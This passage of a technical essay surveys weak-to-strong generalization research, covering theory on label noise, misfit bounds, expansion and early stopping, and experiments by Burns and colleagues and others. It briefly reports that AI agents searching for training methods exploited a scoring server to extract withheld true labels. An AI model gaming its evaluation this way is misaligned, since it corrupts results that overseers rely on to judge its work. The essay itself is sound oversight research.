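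A learner can adopt a supervisor's error even if the supervisor doesn't make it every time. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, both of which should be labelled "yes". One makes up 10% of the examples and has the wrong label 60% of the time. The other makes up 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that labels the rarer item "no" disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that minimizes disagreements chooses the wrong rule. If the error rate varies between items but stays below one half on each, a condition called Massart noise, the correct rule still has the fewest disagreements.

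Averaging cannot detect the misread double negatives from the labels alone. The supervisor would give the same labels if it read double negatives correctly and they meant the opposite of what they do. To tell the two cases apart, the student needs a true label for at least one review with a double negative, or prior knowledge of what a double negative means.

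## How a student's prior knowledge corrects weak labels

Averaging cannot remove the error of the supervisor that always misreads double negatives, because a rule that copies the misreading fits the labels better than the correct rule. A student can beat this supervisor only if something keeps it from learning the better-fitting rule. This could be a limit on what the student can represent, a tendency to treat similar reviews alike, a penalty on some solutions, or training that ends before the student learns the error. These all count as prior knowledge (P in the formula for the information limit) because they favour some answers before the student sees a label. They correct the supervisor only if the answers they disfavour are wrong.

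### Errors that the student cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe this idea geometrically. In their model, pretraining gives the student a fixed way of representing the data, and fine-tuning on weak labels adjusts only a final layer. They compare the student to someone who speaks several languages and is learning Italian, who already has much of the knowledge they need and only has to learn how to combine it. The final layer can produce only some functions, so training finds the one among them that is closest to the weak labels.

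Suppose three items have true values T = (1, 1, 0), and the supervisor labels them W = (1.3, 1, 0.4). The student can assign any values to the first two items, but its representation forces it to output 0 on the third. Its closest fit to the labels is S = (1.3, 1, 0).

| Quantity | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error (W against T) | 0.3² + 0² + 0.4² | 0.25 |
| Misfit (S against W) | 0² + 0² + 0.4² | 0.16 |
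| Student's error (S against T) | 0.3² + 0² + 0² | 0.09 |

The student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the student's error on the weak labels after training. The student has learned the supervisor's error of 0.3, which it can represent, but not the error of 0.4, which it can't.

The result generalises to any convex set of functions that contains the truth. A set is convex if blending any two of its members, in any proportions, gives another member. Let S be the member closest to W. Every point on the line from S to T is then also in the set, so none of them can be closer to W than S is. For any *t* between 0 and 1,

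|W − S − *t*(T − S)|² ≥ |W − S|².

Expanding the left side, cancelling |W − S|² and dividing by *t* gives

2(W − S)·(T − S) ≤ *t*|T − S|².

Since *t* can be as small as we like, (W − S)·(T − S) cannot be positive. Geometrically, the lines from S to W and from S to T meet at a right angle or a wider one. It follows that

|W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² − 2(W − S)·(T − S) ≥ |W − S|² + |S − T|²,

or, rearranged,

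student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The proof needs both assumptions, that the truth lies within the student's reach and that the student's possible answers form a convex set. If the labels were perfect and the true values were (1, 1, 0.4), the same student would still answer (1, 1, 0). Its misfit would again be 0.16, but its error would also be 0.16, while the supervisor's would be 0. Misfit measures how much of the signal the student discards, and we can conclude that the discarded part was error only if we assume the truth is within the student's reach. Convexity is needed because a student that can answer only 0 or 1 will pick 1 when the label is 0.6, since 1 is nearer. If the truth is 0, the student's squared error is 1 and the supervisor's is 0.36.

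The proof also assumes squared error and a student that finds the exact minimum with unlimited labels. Charikar and colleagues relax some of these assumptions, but the bound becomes looser. If the student's best function has a squared error of ε, the bound loosens by a term proportional to √ε. Training on only n labels adds terms proportional to 1/n^(1/4), so halving those terms takes sixteen times as many labels.

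A lower squared error does not guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose the earlier student, whose prior knowledge left two opposite labellings, can also choose any blend of the two, which makes its set convex. With "yes" written as 1 and "no" as −1, if the supervisor is right 40% of the time, the closest blend is the wrong labelling scaled down to a fifth of its size. The average squared error falls from 2.4 to 1.44, a drop of 0.96, which equals the misfit. But every answer has the wrong sign, so accuracy falls from 40% to zero.

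Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the bound to a family of loss functions called Bregman divergences. For classification, this covers cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability given to the true label. The misfit is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on their order. The theorem requires the student's distribution to come first, whereas standard training puts the supervisor's first. The usual final layer for classification also does not give a convex set of probabilities, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a blend of *k* final layers, which leaves an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

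Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with *k* = 100 on four language datasets, using the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger ones. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss on true labels, as the theory predicts. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem rules out if its assumptions hold. This happened mainly because the students could not represent the truth exactly, since they had a substantial loss even when trained on true labels. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the truth with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, the gain and misfit were much closer. So on real tasks, part of the misfit is correct information that the student has lost.

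In this theory, a student that can reproduce its supervisor's function exactly has no misfit and no guaranteed gain, so extra capacity can be a disadvantage. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that if a student outperforms its supervisor because of such a restriction, it may simply have a different bias rather than be stronger.

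### Errors that would spread to similar items

A student might be able to represent an error but not copy it without making other mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* develops this idea for a supervisor that labels film reviews by a crude rule. The supervisor labels a review favourable if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and unfavourable if "horrible" occurs more often. If the counts are equal, it gives no label. A student could therefore improve on the supervisor both by correcting wrong labels (pseudolabel correction) and by classifying the reviews left unlabelled (coverage expansion).

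Suppose a favourable review complains of horrible traffic on the way to a wonderful film. The labelling rule marks it unfavourable, but correctly labels a paraphrase that mentions terrible traffic and an incredible film. If the student gives paraphrases the same answer, it must contradict one of these labels. When most paraphrases of a mislabelled review have correct labels, the student contradicts fewer labels by correcting the mistake than by copying it.

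The formal condition is called expansion. Within one class, such as the favourable reviews, let G be the correctly labelled items and B the mislabelled ones. Call two items neighbours if they are paraphrases, or similar in some other chosen sense. Expansion with constant *c* requires that, for every large enough set U of items in G that the student might get right,

share of B that neighbours U > *c* × (share of G that U makes up).

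Suppose *c* is 0.8, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the student gets 95% of G right. Then more than 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, of the mislabelled items have a neighbour that the student gets right. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, it gets those mislabelled items right too. Its overall error is then less than 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 24%, or 6.9%, compared with 10% for the labels. The student disagrees with more than 12% of the labels, so here too its corrections appear as misfit.

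A similar argument covers unlabelled items. In the ideal case, where expansion is perfect and the student is fully consistent,

error on unlabelled items ≤ (disagreement with the labels − α) / (1 − 2α),

where α is the share of labels that are wrong. With 10% of labels wrong and a disagreement of 14%, the error is at most 5%. The right-hand side is the previous section's formula for random errors, solved for the rule's error rate. The theorem assumes that unlabelled items have correctly and incorrectly labelled neighbours in the usual proportions. Seen from the unlabelled items, the supervisor's systematic errors then behave like random ones.

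The student in the experiment was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. The student's error rates are the worst of five runs.

| Film reviews | Labels wrong | Measured expansion | Student wrong, labelled reviews | Student wrong, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 11% | 0.85 | 4% | 16% |
| Favourable | 33% | 0.50 | 35% | 29% |

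The student corrected the labels of the unfavourable reviews, which had high expansion, but not those of the favourable ones. This matched the bound, which predicted a maximum error of 5% for the unfavourable reviews and 37% for the favourable ones. However, two classes in one dataset are a weak test. Measuring expansion also requires true labels, because the experimenter must know which items belong in B. The search for the worst case was heuristic and may have missed it.

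The theory assumes that the student gives neighbouring items the same answer, either always or, in a more general version, for most items and most of their neighbours. A student that only counts words may not do this. It can copy the labels perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word zero, but it then learns nothing about the remaining reviews. The student needs prior knowledge of which items share an answer, and the labels then supply that answer. In the double-negative example, a student that treats "not bad at all" like "good" cannot adopt the misreading without also getting many plain reviews wrong.

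### Easy and hard patterns in the same example

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, apply expansion to items that the supervisor cannot judge. They divide the evidence in each item into easy patterns, which both models can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. In a film review, an easy pattern might be open praise or blame, while a hard one might be a remark that the reviewer checked the time twice in the first ten minutes.

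Suppose the supervisor understands only open statements. It is right about 90% of the reviews that contain one and about half of the rest.

| Evidence in the review | Share of reviews | Supervisor right | Student right, if it learns the hard pattern perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open statement only | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Hint only | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| All reviews | 100% | 82% | 94% |

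The student learns what the hints mean from reviews that contain both kinds of evidence, because the supervisor labels most of those correctly. It can then judge reviews that contain only hints. In a set of 10,000 reviews, it has 2,000 useful examples of the hard pattern. In simulations by Shin and colleagues, a student with very few overlapping examples struggled with the hard pattern and could get worse at the easy one. With more overlapping examples, it improved sharply and eventually approached the accuracy of a student trained on true labels. Shin and colleagues recommend looking for data with more overlap. Their method uses the supervisor's lower confidence to identify items with only hard patterns, then looks for overlapping items that resemble them.

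The supervisor cannot detect hints, so in the simplest version of the model it gives the same label to every review that contains only hints. If that label is "unfavourable", a flexible student could fit the labels very well by learning to say "unfavourable" whenever a review makes no open statement. The theorem excludes this by assuming expansion between the two groups and a student that treats a hint the same way with or without an open statement. In the information account, the student learns what the hint means from the labels on overlapping reviews, and its prior knowledge lets it recognise the hint and assume that the meaning stays the same.

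The division of labour can also be reversed. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a task such as holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The student already has the hard component, reasoning, from pretraining because it is useful in many tasks, and learns the easy, language-specific component, vocabulary, from the supervisor. They prove that after one step of training, a supervisor with no pretraining has learned only the easy component, whereas a pretrained student that takes one step on the supervisor's labels has both. The labels contain nothing about the hard component, so that part of the student's advantage comes entirely from P. They warn that too much training on the labels could make the student forget the hard component.

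### Stopping before the student learns the errors

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories by the advantage they give the student: greater capacity, heavier or better-directed regularisation, or early stopping. Regularisation is any method that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and early stopping is one of the simplest.

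Medvedev and colleagues show how this correction works in random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. Neither the supervisor nor the student is pretrained. The supervisor has few units and an unlimited supply of true labels, so its only errors come from functions its units cannot represent. The student has far more units and sees only the supervisor's labels, which it could copy exactly.

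Any function such a network computes is a sum of simpler components, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The student learns each component of the supervisor's function at that component's own speed λ, so after training for a time *t* it has learned a share 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of it. Suppose the three numbers in the earlier example now stand for components, with the truth still (1, 1, 0) and the supervisor's function (1.3, 1, 0.4). The first two components have a speed of 1 and the third has a speed of 0.01.

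| Training time | Student's function | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.82, 0.63, 0.00) | 0.167 |
| 5 | (1.29, 0.99, 0.02) | 0.085 |
| 50 | (1.30, 1.00, 0.16) | 0.115 |
| 500 | (1.30, 1.00, 0.40) | 0.248 |

By time 5 the student has learned nearly all of the two fast components and almost none of the slow one, which contains only error. By time 500 it has become a copy of its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes early stopping in a similar set-up as a cutoff, where the student imitates the supervisor on components no more complex than the true function and barely changes on the others.

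Medvedev and colleagues prove that, in the networks they study, most of a large supervisor's error lies in slow components, so the PGR (measured here with squared error) approaches 1 as the supervisor grows. They also prove that the student's improvement has a limit. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, a supervisor with error L cannot produce a student with an error below

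(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4,

which is at least ¾L².

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible error of the student |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A student can be much better than a good supervisor, but not much better than one that has learned almost nothing. If the supervisor's error is L, a chain of students, each learning from the one before, still has an error above (1 − √(1 − L))², however long the chain. For L = 0.5, this bound is about 0.086. These limits apply to random-feature networks and to other training methods that only shrink the supervisor's function. Nobody has shown that they apply to language models.

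The prior knowledge is the order in which the network learns, which comes from its architecture. It helps because the theorem assumes that the truth consists entirely of fast components. If the true function were (1, 1, 0.4), stopping at time 5 would remove something correct. Training must also stop at the right time. If an experimenter chooses that time by checking true labels, the student receives outside feedback, which counts as E in the information account.

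### Penalties on large weights

Ridge regression discourages overfitting by adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant λ (unrelated to the learning speeds above) times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty shrinks the model's weights towards zero. In the three-component example, reducing all of the supervisor's numbers by 19% would cut its squared error from 0.25 to 0.144. A student with a suitable penalty could make this correction without knowing which component is wrong.

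The student would gain nothing, however, if the supervisor had already shrunk its answers by the right amount. Moniri and Hassani prove this for large linear models in which all input directions are equally important. The best ridge penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the noise in its training data times the number of weights per training example. With 500 weights, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, no ordinary ridge penalty lets the student outperform it. If it is below, a student with more examples than weights can outperform the supervisor by applying a small penalty. A student with fewer examples than weights can do so only for a limited range of penalties, and sometimes not at all. This kind of gain is little evidence about supervising stronger models, because the supervisor could have achieved it by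 training with the right penalty.

Pretraining can remove the restriction. Moniri and Hassani consider a student that has learned a direction from pretraining and penalises weights in that direction less. The direction's correlation with the true one, ζ, measures how relevant the student's prior knowledge is. They show that the lighter penalty lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ², so a correlation of 0.9 lowers it nine times as much as one of 0.3. If ζ is high enough, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty, but it can't if ζ is zero.

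A shortage of labels can also act like a penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines a student that has the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor and is trained without a penalty or early stopping. If the student is linear and has fewer labels than weights, many settings of the weights fit the labels perfectly, and standard training from zero finds the smallest. The supervisor's own weights also fit its labels, so the student's weights can't be larger overall and are usually smaller.

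### When the student falls to chance

A student can even fit every wrong label and still classify new items well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, and Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that it can happen with a supervisor whose accuracy is barely above 50%. Their student has many more features than labels, including all the features its supervisor uses. Fitting the wrong labels spreads small errors over a huge number of unimportant features, while evidence about the truth builds up in a feature that the student's representation emphasises. The student's accuracy on new items is

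½ + arctan(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the ratio of the true signal that survives training to the contamination from everything else. A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

As the models and datasets grow, *r* tends to infinity and the student becomes almost perfect if the number of weak labels is above a threshold; otherwise, *r* tends to zero and the student falls to chance. The threshold is lower when the student's features emphasise the true direction more strongly. A student with the same features as its supervisor cannot become a good classifier if the supervisor is at chance, so models in this setting cannot bootstrap themselves.

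Wu and Sahai's result is compatible with the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved, under which a very poor supervisor cannot have a good student, because the limit applies to squared error and Wu and Sahai count correct classifications. If a student outputs 0.01 for every "yes" and −0.01 for every "no", when the correct values are 1 and −1, its squared error is about 0.98 even though it classifies every example correctly.

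The proof assumes normally distributed features and a true label that depends on one emphasised feature. In more realistic data, Wu and Sahai expect the student to move between intermediate error rates rather than from chance to perfection. They also conjecture a third phase, in which the student has so many weak labels that it learns to imitate the supervisor. In the information account, each label adds a tiny amount to I(T;S), so the student needs a great many, and P supplies the emphasis on the right feature.

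### What pretraining must already contain

The random-feature networks show that, without pretraining, a student can beat its supervisor on functions that the architecture happens to learn quickly. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study functions that lack this advantage. The correct answer depends on one direction in a *d*-dimensional space, but with no linear or quadratic trend. If a student starts from a random direction, its correlation with the right one is roughly 1/√*d*, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to *d*, this student makes essentially no progress, even with true labels, so it ends up worse than any supervisor that has learned something.

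In one model of weak-to-strong training, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this variation is large enough to detect and its direction is close to the one that determines the answer, the student starts near the correct direction. Training then provably moves it closer until the supervisor's bias stops it, provided that the bias and the training steps are small enough. The proof requires the student to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the function, but in simulations it could start about 50 degrees away and still improve.

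The variation in the unlabelled data identifies a line through the space but not which end of it means "yes". Yao and colleagues let the student choose the end that agrees better with the weak labels. That choice requires one bit of information from the supervisor, the same bit it provided in the earlier example of two opposite labellings.

They also tested real language models, using as students copies saved at different stages of pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters from the same families supervised them on judging which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest students, including about the first 15 Pythia copies, failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones improved, overtook the supervisors and then levelled off. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, about 90% of the variation in the students' performance was explained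 by how well a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from the model's internal activity. This relationship is less surprising because the students were themselves linear classifiers on the same fixed activity. But the fact that only later copies beat their supervisors supports the main claim that the relevant concept has to be in the model before weak labels can bring it out.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives the student less to start with. Pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to a subspace but has not identified its direction. In the simulation, the subspace has 128 of the full space's 1,024 dimensions. Specifying a direction therefore takes 127 numbers instead of 1,023, so the supervisor has much less to teach. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theory predicts that the student needs around 1,400 training steps, compared with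 more than 100 million for ordinary training on true labels with inputs from the whole space. In the simulation, weakly supervised units that started close enough to the target reached a correlation of about 0.95 with it within 10,000 steps, while ordinary training had not finished after 20 million. Much of this advantage comes from the choice of inputs, because the weakly supervised student generates nearly all of its examples inside the subspace.

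The weakly supervised student also kept a second, related feature from pretraining almost intact, whereas ordinary training on true labels overwrote much of it. The proof of this assumes, among other conditions, that the second task has enough units of its own. It covers only the network's first layer, so it does not show that the final answers on the second task stay good.

The theorem has a more important limit on the target task. Its bound on the student's error in finding the feature cannot go below a floor set by the supervisor's errors and the share of off-topic inputs. The student is better than its supervisor in that it learns the task and keeps other abilities that the specialised supervisor never had. The student could meet the theorem's guarantee and still have a PGR of zero on the task it was trained for.

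## What weak-to-strong experiments have found

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning models that have only been pretrained. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest, so a pair of these models can represent a very large difference in ability.

The experiments used three kinds of task. Burns and colleagues converted 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer. In chess puzzles from Lichess, the model received the moves so far and had to give the best next one. In reward modelling, it predicted which of two chatbot answers a human rater had preferred, using the data that trained ChatGPT's reward models. The labels on the language tasks were probabilities, so they also included the supervisor's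 confidence in each answer.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

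Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the chess results show that a student can do this and still perform well below its ability. With the smallest supervisors, large students solved about as many puzzles as small ones, though the same large models did much better when trained on true labels. In some cases the student ended up worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The weak supervisors' labels failed to draw out what the model knew about chess and seem to have suppressed some of it.

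Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues leave open why it did worse than the language tasks. The PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when they first trained the student on all the candidate answers, without showing which ones the raters preferred. Any information this added came from the answers themselves, some of which people or stronger models may have written. The PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when the experimenters also used true labels, a form of outside feedback, to decide when to stop training.

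Training on weak labels also made more of the student's knowledge usable by a linear classifier. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the base model's internal activity was right 72% of the time. After the model had trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model trained throughout on true labels.

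A later replication with much smaller models had mixed results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained classifiers to filter a language model's training data. A classifier that judged individual tokens (words or parts of words) did better than the weak model that had labelled its examples, but one that judged whole documents did worse than its labeller, possibly because each document supplies hundreds of token labels but only one document label, so the document classifier has far fewer labelling errors to average out.

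### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

To let the student disagree with wrong labels, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which rewards it for being sure of its own answers. The effect is the same as changing the target that the student trains on:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer.

The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This lets the student learn the task from the labels before its own answers carry much weight.

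Suppose α has reached 0.75, and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 on some item. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175. This moves the student slightly further towards "no", even though the supervisor rated "yes" as more likely. If the supervisor had given "yes" a probability of 0.95, the target would be about 0.24, which would move the student slightly towards "yes".

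With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, as one would expect if it works by giving more weight to the student's own predictions, since a smaller student's predictions are less often right. On some datasets, the loss made little difference or hurt performance.

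The confidence loss adds no evidence about any particular answer, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the student's prior knowledge. The loss does use one outside fact, that the experimenters had balanced the datasets, to adjust the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". Burns and colleagues found that this adjustment had little effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but helped significantly in a few cases.

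"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tests bootstrapping on chess puzzles. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels a new set for a larger one still, which labels another for the final student. The performance gap recovered (PGR) on chess was high when supervisor and student were close in size and low when they were far apart. As this pattern would suggest, several small steps worked better than one big one, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

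A chain of this kind can go beyond the information its first supervisor provides only because each new model brings its own pretraining. The models all share a pretraining dataset, so the final student had probably already been pretrained on everything the intermediate models had. The intermediate steps are therefore more likely to help by producing labels that the next model can learn from than by adding new knowledge of chess.

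### What the student had already read

The experiments may make this use of prior knowledge look easier than it will be with more capable models. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly included science questions much like those in the benchmarks, along with people's answers. It also included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage". The student was already trained on examples of human-level performance on the task, so the weak labels only have to bring that performance out. No such examples exist for abilities that exceed those of people, which a model might acquire in other ways, such as through reinforcement learning.

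Some of the knowledge was certainly easy to elicit. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after full training on true labels.

Burns and colleagues tested a case without leakage by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students had seen no category labels in pretraining, yet they classified images much better than AlexNet. Pretraining had taught them to distinguish kinds of image, and the weak labels supplied the names. This is good evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But people recognise these categories easily, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak labels can bring out a concept that the supervisor lacks.

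### What the supervisor adds

The usual explanation is the student's knowledge, but the supervisor has also learned from true labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to measure how much the supervisor's knowledge contributes. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the same language tasks, using the confidence loss. The average accuracies were as follows.

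| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

The averages give a PGR of 0.46. They also show that the "weak" supervisor initially outperformed the student on these tasks, so the student had something to learn from it.

Goel and colleagues then asked whether a student gains more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes. They measured similarity as agreement beyond what chance would produce:

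similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 84%, they are 16 points above that level out of a possible 32, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

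The student gained less on tasks where it and its supervisor were more alike, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor both disagrees with it more and has more room to improve. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. They note that they have not shown that the difference in mistakes causes the gain.

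Goel and colleagues also sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and a student trained on true labels got them right. When only the student trained on true labels was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. It could not have copied those answers from the supervisor, so they are evidence of its own knowledge. When only the supervisor was right, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that these answers can only have come from the supervisor.

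That goes too far, because two training runs rarely make exactly the same mistakes, and a student that guessed on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. A fairer comparison would be with a second student trained on true labels from a different random start. Goel and colleagues propose a higher ceiling, 89.2%, which counts an item as attainable if either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels gets it right. This ceiling has the same problem, since on yes-or-no questions a supervisor that answered at random would raise it to about 93%.

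Differences between models also don't reveal which supervisor a student should learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for linear students and squared error. In its example, the inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical under two possible truths. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 under the first truth and raises it by 1 under the second. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, but a limited number of true labels can. The number needed depends on what the unlabelled data leave unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

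### AI agents search for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for training methods. The supervisor was an open Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was another with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, a version of the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues got a PGR of about 0.1. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

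One of the agents' methods, "EM posterior", combines the student's prior knowledge with an explicit model of the supervisor's errors. It is named after expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden answers and improving the model that produces the estimates.

1. The method asks the student, before any training, which answer is better. It words the question in several ways and presents the answers in both orders. The average of the replies becomes a prior probability that A is better, and their spread shows how stable the student's opinion is.
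2. It describes each weak label by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average opinion, the spread of that opinion, and whether the two models agree.
3. It estimates how often the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and how often it chooses A when B is better. Both rates depend on the four features. With no true labels to check against, the method picks the rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
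4. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the weak label into a new probability for each item, and softens the ones that are uncertain.
5. It trains the student on these probabilities, and then repeats the estimates with the trained student's predictions. It does this twice.

After training, the student answers alone. To see what step 4 does, suppose the student initially gives A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses B.

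| Supervisor's estimated accuracy on such items | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 31% |

If a supervisor disagrees with the student and is right 70% of the time, its label lowers the student's confidence but doesn't change the student's answer. A label from a supervisor that is right 90% of the time changes the answer. If the student initially gave both answers equal probability, the result would match the supervisor's label, so the method can correct labels only where the student already gives one answer a higher probability.

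EM posterior reached a PGR of 0.78. Its weakness is that it estimates the supervisor's reliability largely from the student's own predictions. If both models get double negatives wrong, they will agree on those items, which will make the supervisor look reliable there.

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses contrast-consistent search, which looks in the student's activations for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get opposite values. The method then uses the weak labels to determine which end of the direction means "true", as in the set-up of Yao and colleagues. It also uses them in other ways, such as giving more weight to examples on which the two models agree.

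True labels contributed to all of these results. The agents had no true labels in their working environment, but they could submit unlimited predictions to a server that held the labels and returned a PGR, so every score gave them outside feedback. Choosing the best of 1,000 submissions uses only ten bits of information, which is far too little to encode the answers to a large test but enough to favour a variant that did well by luck. Some agents also exploited the server to get information about the true labels that the researchers had meant to withhold. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against true labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

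Results on other tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical solutions and computer code, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relies heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker on code.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried EM posterior on production data for chat helpfulness, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They say the base model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels, which corresponds to a prior too close to 50% in the table above. They suspect that a better way of asking might have brought out stronger preferences.

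### Filtering weak labels with true ones

The agents' server revealed true labels indirectly, but a method can also use them openly. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a dataset with true labels to train a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer is right, based on the supervisor's internal activity. The network then scores the supervisor's answers on the target task, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones. The accuracies below are for a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion, both Qwen3 models.

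| Model | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0.0% |
| Student, random selection of weak labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student, most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Student, true labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

On general knowledge, the student trained on trusted labels matched the one trained on true labels, which gives it a PGR of 1.00 by the usual formula. But a student trained on randomly selected weak labels has a PGR of 0.97, and the student before any training already has 0.78. A student may therefore get a high PGR while learning very little from the supervisor, because the formula measures progress from the supervisor's accuracy rather than from the student's accuracy before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the untrained student's accuracy, which gives 87% for random selection and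 101% for trusted labels, so their "recovery" figures are not comparable with PGRs.

The chess column shows a stranger result, in which a supervisor that solved 7% of the puzzles raised its student from zero to 38%. The untrained student's score of zero depends on how the experimenters ran the test, so the student may have learned from the labels mostly what kind of answer to give. The supervisor's wrong moves may also have been too scattered to form a pattern, as with the simulated experts who were right only 20% of the time.

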